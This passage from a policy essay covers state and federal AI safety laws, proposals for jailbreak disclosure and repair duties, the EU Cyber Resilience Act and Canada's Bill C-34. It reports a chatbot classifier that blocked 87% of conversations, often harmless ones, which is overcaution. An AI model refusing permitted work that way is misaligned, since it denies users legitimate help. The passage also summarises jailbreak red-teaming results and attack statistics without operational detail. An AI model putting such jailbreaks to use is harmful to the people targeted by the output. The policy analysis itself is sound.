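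California has started to address who is qualified to do such work. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills about auditors. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating organizations that assess AI risks as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency will consider their technical expertise, their methods and their independence from the companies they assess. It must also decide when to suspend or remove an organization, for example for misleading the state or for poor cybersecurity. Designated organizations will report annually to the agency and the legislature on their standards and methods.

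The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire one of these organizations, publish anything or report a jailbreak. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the system voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The bill sets no fine for developers that stay out, and the main sanction for an organization is losing its designation.

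A developer might still want an audit in case someone sues it. Under SB 813, an audit performed to a recognized standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer could use a good audit to argue that it had been careful, while the victim could argue that the auditors never tested the jailbreak that caused the harm.

The California and Illinois approaches would work better together. Illinois requires audits but mostly lets developers decide which auditors are competent. California will identify competent organizations, though it doesn't require developers to hire them for audits. The Illinois duty begins on the day California's criteria are due, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has approved any.

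### The argument over state laws

The simplest argument for state action is that Congress has not acted. McNerney says Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, argues more generally that the states are "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to follow (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

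The three laws offer some evidence for his view. New York took most of California's text but shortened the deadline for reports and gave an office the power to write more rules. Illinois kept the shorter deadline and added audits. Its bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reports. Their support shows that leading developers think they can accept outside audits, though it may also mean that the law requires little that they were not already prepared to do.

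Opponents worry about conflicting rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging "patchwork" of state laws, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points to the different incident-reporting deadlines in New York (72 hours) and California (15 days). Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants one national standard. He warns that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses and might lead some services to leave a state. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that the figure rests on the association's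 own assumptions.

This argument is stronger against state AI laws in general than against these three. A developer can meet all the reporting deadlines by reporting an incident to each state within 72 hours, and can publish one plan that meets New York's stricter wording. Small businesses don't train models with 10²⁶ operations. Once state officials approve an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, all three laws also let a developer follow that rule instead, although Illinois also expects it to require similar audits. The burden would grow if other states defined incidents differently or required conflicting tests.

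Expertise is a better reason for federal action. State emergency managers and financial regulators would struggle to judge how dangerous a new jailbreak is, while CAISI already tests frontier models and can work with the intelligence agencies. The three laws cover catastrophic risks, and Fiefia himself would leave those that cross state lines to the federal government, while keeping state control over matters such as fraud and children's safety. But he also plans to reintroduce his Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports, presumably because he doesn't want to wait for Congress.

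### Federal preemption as of December 2026

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which is called preemption. Industry's supporters came close to winning broad preemption in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His order of December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and denied certain broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. In February 2026, the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it considered Fiefia's bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed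 statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides state AI laws that conflict with it.

None of these measures is a statute. In Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. Courts have not settled the question. Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. Federal pressure can therefore change state laws even if the legal theory behind it is wrong.

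A draft House AI bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Fiefia, one of the signers, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state might then be unable to add jailbreaks to its list of reportable incidents.

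The November elections weakened the case for waiting on such a bill. Democrats won Congress and took full control of six more state governments. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may now move faster than Congress. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

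A floor would suit Butler, who wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, but it would give Schruers much less of the uniformity he wants. It could also be hard to apply. Suppose Congress required developers to report every severe jailbreak within 15 days, while New York still required reports of a much narrower set of incidents within 72 hours. The federal rule would cover more events and New York's would be faster, so a court might have to decide which was more protective. Congress could avoid most such disputes by requiring each duty to be compared separately. New York could then keep its deadline for the incidents it already covers, and the federal rule would apply to the rest.

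## Proposals for a duty to receive reports and fix known jailbreaks

The EU and state laws mainly concern what developers tell officials and the public, and contain few rules about what a developer must do when an outsider reports a jailbreak. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS Research, and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave proposed a way to handle such reports. They based it on coordinated disclosure in software security, where a researcher reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed delay.

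Companies could adopt the proposal voluntarily, or a legislature could make most of it compulsory. Requiring developers to accept and answer reports is fairly simple. A duty to remedy, meaning a legal obligation to fix or reduce a known weakness within a set time, is much harder to write, because a jailbreak often still works some of the time after a fix.

### Few places to send a report

Barton-Cooper had tried to report a universal jailbreak himself in October 2025, by emailing the address xAI gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the email without telling him, but he had no way to find out.

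When Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote their proposal, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Both companies run bug bounties for jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but they choose who may take part. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, if they have such programs. Google relies on reporting buttons inside its products. When the two researchers tried these, they could flag an answer as unsafe or illegal but could not describe the technique that produced it.

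*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the paper did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

Participants in the two companies' weapons programs must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless Anthropic consents to disclosure. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher who finds that the same technique works on a competitor's model may therefore not be free to warn the competitor.

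Some secrecy is justified, because criminals could use a jailbreak published before it is fixed. That reason weakens once the fix is ready, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper think NDAs with no end date mostly protect companies' reputations. Their criticism is right when an NDA covers a researcher's general finding, but the exact prompts may need to stay secret for longer because they might still work on other models.

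Anthropic's newer program for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a developer can accept reports with less secrecy. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers, although the program pays nothing. The two researchers attribute this openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the government's order.

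When reporting channels are poor, some researchers skip the bounties and post their jailbreaks on X. Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might sell one on the black market if there were no well-paid legitimate alternative. Developers may also have a legal reason to ignore reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's dangers could later help victims prove negligence.

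### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want developers to start by narrowing their NDAs to cover only harmful answers and full prompts. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak was fixed or a set period had passed, and could warn governments and other affected developers sooner. Developers would accept reports all year, publish the standards they use to grade them, and share jailbreak data with one another. If a researcher disputed a grade, an independent expert would ideally review it. The company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would publish statistics on how often it did so.

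Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of this work. It would verify researchers' identities, grade each jailbreak on a common scale, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help researchers publish with credit and pay them from a fund supported by developers. It would also publish the number of jailbreaks found in each model and how long each developer took to fix them.

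The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for software since 1988. It accepts reports, coordinates repairs among the affected companies and publishes advisories afterward, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

Longpre and his co-authors have built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form that connects AI researchers to this system. The form has six required questions and up to 30 in all. It produces a standardized report that a researcher can download or send to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more. But they released FLARE-AI in July as a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly.

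CERT/CC is one possible recipient of jailbreak reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a CVE number, the standard public label for a software flaw.

Some jailbreaks may not count as vulnerabilities under the CVE program's definition. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that the program defines a vulnerability by its harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for growing a virus may harm none of these. The paper proposes the broader term "flaw", which would also cover problems such as bias. It adds that a report about an AI model's behavior needs more statistical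 support than a single alarming answer, because the behavior varies.

CNAS proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them along with variants, test them on other companies' models, judge their severity and authorize publication. The agencies would also meet monthly with developers to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

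If reports go to the government, officials can act on them, which would help in an emergency. But after the Fable 5 order, a developer may hesitate to report a jailbreak that could justify another order. An independent clearinghouse would probably receive more reports, but if developers paid for it, it might be reluctant to embarrass them. A law could combine the two approaches by having an independent body receive all the reports and pass the severe ones to CAISI.

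Any central collection of unfixed jailbreaks would also attract attackers, as Longpre and colleagues warn. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but a clearinghouse that coordinates fixes over several weeks would have to store them.

### Google's objection

Google doesn't think disclosure programs are the right solution for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave and Barton-Cooper quote this passage and reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

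Supporters and opponents of a duty to fix known jailbreaks are each right about some of them. Anthropic trained a classifier against the Fable 5 technique in less than three weeks, but it expects jailbreaks that exploit a model's fundamental capabilities to take much longer to fix. Google therefore has a good argument against a single deadline for all repairs. It is a weak argument against a duty to accept reports, because engineers working on a long repair also need to know which attacks work. During that work, the developer can monitor accounts for the technique or restrict the riskiest functions.

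### What a statute could require

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) already sets rules of this kind for ordinary products, covering software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready* that companies had until then disclosed flaws mainly voluntarily, and that the act makes reporting to regulators a legal duty. The reporting duty began on September 11, 2026, and the duties to fix flaws and have a disclosure policy begin on December 11, 2027.

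A law on jailbreaks could follow a report from its arrival to publication:

| Step | Possible rule for jailbreaks | Cyber Resilience Act rule for product flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channel | Open to anyone, all year | A contact address and a disclosure policy |
| Safe harbor | No lawsuits or account bans for good-faith testing | Countries are encouraged to protect researchers |
| Acknowledgment | A reply and tracking number within a few days | No set deadline for replying to a researcher |
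| Severity triage | A score with written reasons | An assessment of the product's risks |
| Mitigation | A deadline that depends on severity | Fix flaws "without delay", in relation to the risk |
| Retesting | Test the reported technique and reworded versions | Test the product effectively and regularly |
| Notice | Tell the government and other affected developers | Tell authorities about flaws that attackers are exploiting, and tell the makers of flawed components |
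| Publication | A general account after the repair or a fixed delay | Details after an update is available, with a further delay if publication is too risky |

The safe harbor would fill one of the largest gaps, because trying to obtain harmful answers usually violates a developer's usage policy. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, supports safe harbors because broad terms of service can discourage people from looking for flaws.

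A developer monitoring an account can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker. Professional testers could register in advance, but a customer who finds a jailbreak by accident could not. A law could protect such a customer from the moment they report it, provided they have not misused or spread the results. However, a developer's promise can't override criminal law. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be illegal even when it is evidence of a flaw, so FLARE-AI doesn't accept such material and directs people to the proper authorities.

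Acknowledging a report is the easiest step. The CERT Coordination Center already emails each reporter a tracking number, according to its *Submitting a case*. A duty to do the same would have given Barton-Cooper a record that xAI had received his email, and made it harder for the company to claim later that it did not know.

The first severity score should be open to revision. CNAS reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. CNAS would therefore consider the length of task a jailbreak works on, which neither industry scale scores separately.

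Suppose a law gave developers two business days to acknowledge a report, five to score it and 14 days to deal with a severe jailbreak. Anthropic took more than two weeks to train its classifier and restore Fable 5, so it would have missed a 14-day deadline for a full repair. It could have met a deadline for reducing the danger, since taking the model offline did that immediately and a temporary filter might have done it with less disruption. Deadlines should therefore apply to reducing the danger, and the developer could propose a date for the full repair.

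### The European reporting clock

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker has exploited a flaw in its product, and must describe the flaw and any measures it has taken within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other mitigating measure becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform.

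The reporting deadlines don't limit the time for a repair, because the 14 days begin only when a fix or mitigating measure is available. The 24-hour and 72-hour limits run from when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a customer complaint or a media report counts the same as the manufacturer's own discovery.

The trigger is broader than the one in the EU AI Act or the three state laws, because exploitation is enough even if nobody was hurt. That would be a useful minimum for jailbreaks. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak chatbots and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, so such a duty could apply to real cases. But it would still miss a severe jailbreak that only a researcher had used. A statute could cover both situations by requiring a report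 when a jailbreak reached a high severity score or a developer learned that criminals were using it.

Other parts of the act would transfer well. Reporting a flaw does not in itself increase the manufacturer's liability, so manufacturers have less reason to fear creating a record. A jailbreak law could copy this protection without excusing a developer that reported a jailbreak and then did nothing. The national response team can also delay passing on sensitive information, for example while a fix is being prepared, so an early report need not spread the technique.

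A duty to tell other developers about a jailbreak would require new rules. A manufacturer covered by the act must report a flaw in a component to whoever makes or maintains it, but competing chatbots usually don't share such a supplier, even though the same jailbreak may work on both. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement for its members to exchange such information, but outsiders can't see how much they use it.

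Publishing a jailbreak mainly lets outsiders learn from it and check how quickly the developer responded. A general description and a repair date are usually enough for both. Users of ordinary software also need to know about a flaw so they can install the update, but a hosted chatbot's users have nothing to install.

### Whether the act covers chatbots

The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the act's scope in July 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, an app that users download and install is a covered product, but a web application used only through a browser generally is not. The act may therefore cover a chatbot's phone app but not the same chatbot in a browser.

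The act covers an installed app's remote processing if the manufacturer designed it and the app needs it to perform one of its functions. A chatbot app can do very little without the model on the developer's servers, so the act probably covers that model too. But Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission has left the overlap with the AI Act to possible future guidance.

Even if the act covers the app, it may not cover the jailbreak. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a "cyber threat" can exploit, and most of its requirements protect a product's data and functions. A jailbreak can leave the user's data and the developer's servers untouched while producing something that harms other people. The 24-hour deadline also applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. A developer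 that bans jailbreaking has arguably refused permission, but this wording more naturally describes a break-in.

Prompt injection fits the act much better, because an attacker who hijacks someone's AI agent may steal files or run malicious code on that person's computer. The developer of an installed agent may therefore have 24 hours to report a prompt injection that criminals are using, but may have no duty under the act to report a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to help with biological weapons.

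From December 2027, the act requires products to go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to a risk assessment. If a jailbreak law applied the same rule to every jailbreak, a developer that knew of a trivial one might have to postpone its launch. A jailbreak law should limit any such ban to severe cases.

### "Fix", "block rate" or "reasonable steps"

The wording of the duty to remedy would largely determine what developers did. The figures below are illustrative.

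If a repair leaves a jailbreak working in 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% in 300. An attacker might well be that persistent, since GAO's investigators sent more than 300 prompts to one company's chatbot.

A tester who tried the jailbreak on the repaired model only 20 times would have an 82% chance of seeing no successes, and could honestly report that the jailbreak was gone. If a law required developers to "fix" known jailbreaks without defining the word, a lenient regulator might accept those 20 tests, while a strict one could penalize the developer for a single success in 300. The law would need to specify the number of tests and the number of successes allowed.

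Monitoring can reduce the danger without changing the model. If the developer closes the attacker's account after 20 attempts, the chance of success falls to 18%. But an attacker with five accounts would have 100 attempts and a 63% chance again, unless the developer could link the accounts. Real attempts also aren't independent, so the chance of success will be higher than these figures if the attacker learns from each refusal, and lower if the attacker repeats a request that the model always refuses.

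A law could instead require a minimum block rate, the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop. Imagine 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and three possible filters:

| Filter | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 990 | 10 | 99,990 |
| Catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 3% | 999 | 1 | 299,970 |
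| Blocks everything | 1,000 | 0 | 9,999,000 |

Moving from the first filter to the second stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks about 200,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile for biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic, but probably not for minor hacking questions. A filter that blocks everything would satisfy a law that set only a minimum block rate, so the law would also have to limit how often filters block harmless requests.

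A single block rate is even less reliable when users can reword a jailbreak. Suppose the safeguards stop the reported version 99% of the time, but a reworded version succeeds in 20% of attempts. Someone who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once with the original and about an 89% chance with the reworded version. A developer tested only on the original would appear to have complied.

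The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act deals with a similar problem in software. According to Orrick, manufacturers must regularly review whether new threats require different tests, rather than just repeat the same ones at intervals. A jailbreak law could likewise have an independent tester try reworded jailbreaks that the developer had not seen.

The law would also have to define when a reworded jailbreak is new. If every variation started a new deadline, a developer could patch one wording at a time without fixing the underlying weakness. But a developer given no extra time for variations might break the law as soon as somebody found another wording. A reasonable compromise would treat close variants as part of the original report for a few months and require a broader repair if they kept appearing.

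A duty to take "reasonable steps" would not force developers to make impossible promises, and it would take into account the downside of blocking harmless requests. But the phrase is vague, and almost any company can describe its efforts as reasonable. Comparing a developer with its competitors would help. Two of the four models FAR.AI tested in July withstood every combination of publicly known techniques it tried, so a large developer would struggle to justify leaving its model open to such a technique for months. If a new technique defeated every company's model, a regulator could ask whether the developer had restricted risky functions and watched for misuse while it worked on a fix.

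The best statute would probably set firm deadlines for steps the developer controls, such as replying to reports, scoring them, adding temporary protections and retesting. For the final repair, it would require the developer to take reasonable steps. It would also require the developer to report both the harmful requests that still got through and the harmless ones it blocked, so that the regulator could tell whether a low jailbreak success rate came from a better safeguard or from refusing almost everyone.

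### Open-weight models

These duties assume that the developer can still change the model and monitor its users, but it can do neither with downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Davies reports that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

The Cyber Resilience Act is better suited to these models in one respect, because people download them and run them on their own machines. But the full rules generally don't apply to free and open-source software that nobody monetizes. Organizations that support open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties, and regulators can't fine them for violations.

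An open-weight model may not qualify for this treatment. Orrick explains that free and open-source software must have publicly available source code and a license that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. A model might not meet that definition if its developer publishes the parameters but withholds code or restricts some uses. It is also uncertain whether parameters alone count as "software", which the act defines as computer code.

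For open-weight models, most of the protection from a jailbreak law would have to come before release. The developer could test how easily further training removes the model's refusals, and withhold the parameters if the retrained model would give serious help with weapons. After release, the developer could still accept reports of jailbreaks, warn the sites that host the model and publish a better version.

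Companies that run open-weight models for their own customers have more control than the models' developers, because they can add classifiers, monitor accounts and replace the model. A law could therefore give them the same duty to mitigate jailbreaks as other chatbot providers. Similarly, the Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for their products even when they build in free components. But neither the developer nor the company running the model could stop someone from using a private copy, so the exact technique might have to remain confidential long after hosted services had blocked it.

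### Small developers and legitimate users

A large developer can pay people to read jailbreak reports around the clock, but a company with ten employees may have nobody qualified to judge a report about nerve agents. Longpre and colleagues warn that standardized systems could favor larger organizations, which can afford to connect their software to such systems. A clearinghouse could help by evaluating reports for small companies and sharing fixes.

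The Cyber Resilience Act gives small manufacturers limited relief. They must still send the 24-hour warning, but regulators can't fine them for missing that deadline. A jailbreak law could use similar tiers, requiring every company to provide a contact address and acknowledge reports, but only large developers to arrange outside retesting. Small companies should still have to act on severe jailbreaks, since they can host very capable open-weight models.

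Making reports easier to send would also increase the number that developers have to read. People testing FLARE-AI wanted a short form, while the organizations receiving reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. If a law required developers to answer every complaint about an offensive joke individually, staff would have less time for reports about weapons. Developers should be able to group duplicates and close trivial reports quickly, as long as they keep a record that a regulator can check.

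Security staff and scientists would bear much of the burden of hurried repairs. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 already interrupts routine programming more often, and a company facing a penalty for every missed jailbreak would probably accept many more interruptions. Verified access, one of CNAS's proposals, would let a hospital's security team keep using functions that the developer had restricted for the public. But independent researchers and small organizations might have trouble getting approval, so a law would need to give them a way to apply and to challenge a refusal.

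## Canada and the United Kingdom: duties defined by what a chatbot produces

A law on fixing jailbreaks has to define when a fix is good enough and when a reworded jailbreak counts as new. A legislature could try to avoid both problems by instead listing the kinds of content a chatbot must not produce and holding the company that runs it responsible for that content, whether or not the user needed a jailbreak to get it.

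Canada's government has proposed a law that defines harm by what a chatbot produces, and the UK turned to the same idea after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people in January 2026. Under the Canadian bill, a company's liability would depend on whether it took adequate precautions. A successful jailbreak therefore wouldn't always make the company liable, and the regulator would still have to judge its safeguards.

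### What Canada's bill requires

Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Safe Social Media Act, covers both social media and chatbots. It lists seven kinds of harmful content: intimate images shared without consent, sexual material that victimizes children, content that induces a child to self-harm, content used to bully a child, and content that foments hatred, incites violence or promotes terrorism. A company that runs a covered chatbot must take measures "adequate to mitigate the risk" that the chatbot will communicate any of this to a user. The bill makes no exception for cases where users get around the safeguards.

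Other duties concern the conversation. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The company must also reduce the risk that its chatbot will pose as a doctor, for example, or encourage violence.

Each company would send a safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish a version that could omit confidential technical information. In the plan, the company would have to assess the risks, describe its measures and report how well they work. It would also have to summarize its own research on harmful content, so the regulator would learn the results of red-teaming on these subjects.

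The maximum penalty for a violation is $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day counts as a separate violation. The Commission could also order a company to take specific measures, and a company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to 5% of its revenue or $20 million. The bill sets no deadline for fixing a known jailbreak, but the Commission could order one if it had reasonable grounds to believe the company was breaking its duty.

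The bill is less clear about which chatbots it would cover. The definition requires a chatbot to be publicly accessible in Canada and capable of simulating a sustained human-like relationship. That probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, since people can use them as companions. But the cabinet would later decide how many users a chatbot needs before the duties apply, and could add smaller services that pose a significant risk. In *Everything All At Once* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist regards the chatbot rules as consistent with emerging standards but criticizes the uncertainty over who must follow them. When the House of Commons debated the bill in October, one member claimed that settling every open issue in the text would produce a 1,500-page bill. Geist calls that claim implausible in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026).

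The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The Commons heritage committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of November 16, and Marc Miller, the minister responsible, defended the bill before the committee late that month. MediaPolicy.ca expects changes to the bill (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). If Parliament passes it, the cabinet will decide when it takes effect.

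### The audit behind the bill

Two weeks after the government introduced the bill, three McGill University researchers published *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), which tested how well ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI protect users from the harms listed in the bill. They concluded that voluntary measures were inconsistent and insufficient. Canadian Heritage, the department promoting the bill, partly funds their work.

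The researchers chose ten harmful requests covering six of the bill's seven categories, leaving out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons. One AI model played a determined user, in English and in French, for up to 20 messages per conversation, and another scored the answers. They tried each request up to three times, both through the public apps and through the developer access that other companies use to build products. Meta AI had no public developer access at the time.

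| Chatbot | Attempts that succeeded in the app | Attempts that succeeded through developer access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 62% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 62% |
| Claude | 7% | 2% |
| Meta AI | 5% | Not tested |

Overall, 145 of 420 attempts (about 35%) succeeded. The researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was both convincing and specific, so the failures included vague or partly helpful answers as well as refusals.

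ChatGPT's app looks much safer than its developer access, but the app mostly used a smaller model, so the difference may come from the model, the app's extra protections or both. Gemini's app added essentially no protection. The Claude results come from Haiku 4.5, a small model, and are weak evidence about Anthropic's flagship models.

The gap between providers is too large to be chance variation in small samples, and it supports the case for a legal minimum, as FAR.AI's ranking did. The results for single categories are much less reliable because some are based on only six attempts.

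The audit is also an imperfect test of the bill. The researchers asked for guidance on making fake intimate images, and ChatGPT's app gave it in all six attempts. But the bill defines intimate content as the images themselves, so written advice about tools probably wouldn't count. All four successful attempts against Claude's app produced this kind of advice, so its failure rate in the audit might be zero under the bill as written. The bill may not cover bullying messages either, because the chatbot gives them to the bully and not to the child.

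Developer access may be a larger gap. The bill covers chatbots available on a website or through an app, so it may not cover requests sent directly to a model through developer access. A company that builds a chatbot on Gemini would be responsible for what the chatbot produced only if the chatbot had enough users or the cabinet had designated it.

### Grok and the gap in the UK's law

Steel and colleagues left out Grok because it had too few users, and they did not test whether chatbots would generate images. But images generated by Grok prompted the debate in the UK. Ofcom, the communications regulator, said parts of the conduct fell outside the Online Safety Act, the country's main law on harmful online content.

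Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* lists the types of service the Act covers: services where people share content with other users, search services that cover more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography, including through chatbots. A chatbot that fits none of these descriptions can produce harmful content without its company breaking the Act.

Suppose someone uses a chatbot to make a fake nude image of a colleague. If the person posts it on a social network, where other users can see it, the network has duties under the Act. But the rules for sharing and search services don't apply if the chatbot is in a separate app that doesn't search the web and shows the image only to the person who asked for it. The pornography rules might apply, but they require age checks to keep children from seeing such material, which would not help the colleague.

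The government set out to close this gap by extending the Act's duties on illegal content to chatbots. The company's responsibility would then depend on the image, not on the type of service that produced it or whether the user had needed a jailbreak. If a company restricted its image tools after a scandal, the regulator could begin by checking whether the chatbot still produced the same images.

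Canada's bill would cover many such images directly. Its definition includes AI-generated pictures that show an identifiable person as nude or nearly nude, if viewers are likely to mistake them for real recordings and it is reasonable to suspect the person doesn't consent. An obvious cartoon would not qualify. The bill exempts private messages between people from the social media duties but has no such exemption for private conversations with a chatbot.

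### Who answers for a successful jailbreak

A law based on output can treat a jailbreak in at least three ways. Suppose a user gets a chatbot to write recruitment material for a violent extremist group:

| Rule | Nobody knew of the jailbreak | The jailbreak had been public for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Strict responsibility | The company is liable | The company is liable |
| Adequate or proportionate measures | Probably not liable if its other safeguards were good | Probably liable unless it had contained the risk in another way |
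| Defense if the user worked hard to evade controls | Not liable | Depends on whether copying a public technique counts as hard work |

Strict responsibility is the simplest rule to enforce, but no frontier developer could comply with it for long. A large company might treat the fines as a business expense, while a smaller one might leave the market.

Bill C-34 uses the second rule. A company can also escape a penalty by proving that it exercised due diligence. In *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, the law firm BD&P interprets due diligence as taking all reasonable measures. Putting the burden of proof on the company helps the regulator, because the company has the records of what it knew and when. A company that had ignored a public jailbreak for six months would have a hard time proving due diligence.

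The bill has no separate defense based on the user's effort, and it is better without one. The effort needed to get around safeguards is some evidence of how good they were, but one user's effort is a poor measure of the company's care. A user can copy a published technique in minutes, and software can also do the work, as it did in the Canadian audit. The person in a fake nude image suffers the same harm whether the user spent a minute or a week making it.

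A duty based on what a chatbot produces can be difficult to enforce. Repeated attempts at the same request gave different verdicts in 27% of the combinations that Steel and colleagues tested. The figure for Gemini was 50%. One refusal or one prohibited answer therefore doesn't prove whether a company's measures are adequate. The Commission would need to make many attempts and decide what failure rate was acceptable, which is close to setting a minimum block rate.

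### Fewer technical rules and cheaper tests

A duty based on output has two advantages. The legislature doesn't have to describe jailbreaks, so the law wouldn't need amending each time someone invents a new technique. The duty also covers chatbots that answer harmful requests without a jailbreak, which rules about reported jailbreaks can miss.

This approach also avoids the moving baseline in the industry's severity scales. Under Bill C-34, a company couldn't excuse its chatbot's fake nude image by showing that a competitor's chatbot would have made it.

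Testing is also cheap. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on outside access to AI models, though they ran the attacking model on university computers and discarded many attempts that went wrong. A regulator would spend more on staff and legal work, but it could afford to repeat the tests whenever a company changed its model.

During the audit, Google released a new version of one Gemini model, and the overall success rate of attempts to get harmful content barely changed, from 58% to 62%. But successful attempts to get self-harm content fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those for bullying content rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. A chatbot that passed a test before release could be much less safe in some areas a few months later.

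### The incentive to refuse too much

Meta AI was the safest chatbot in the audit's app tests and also the clearest example of overblocking. Its classifier stopped 87% of conversations, often at a harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. This behavior improved Meta's score because Steel and colleagues did not count wrongly blocked requests, though they acknowledge that a useless product can look perfectly safe.

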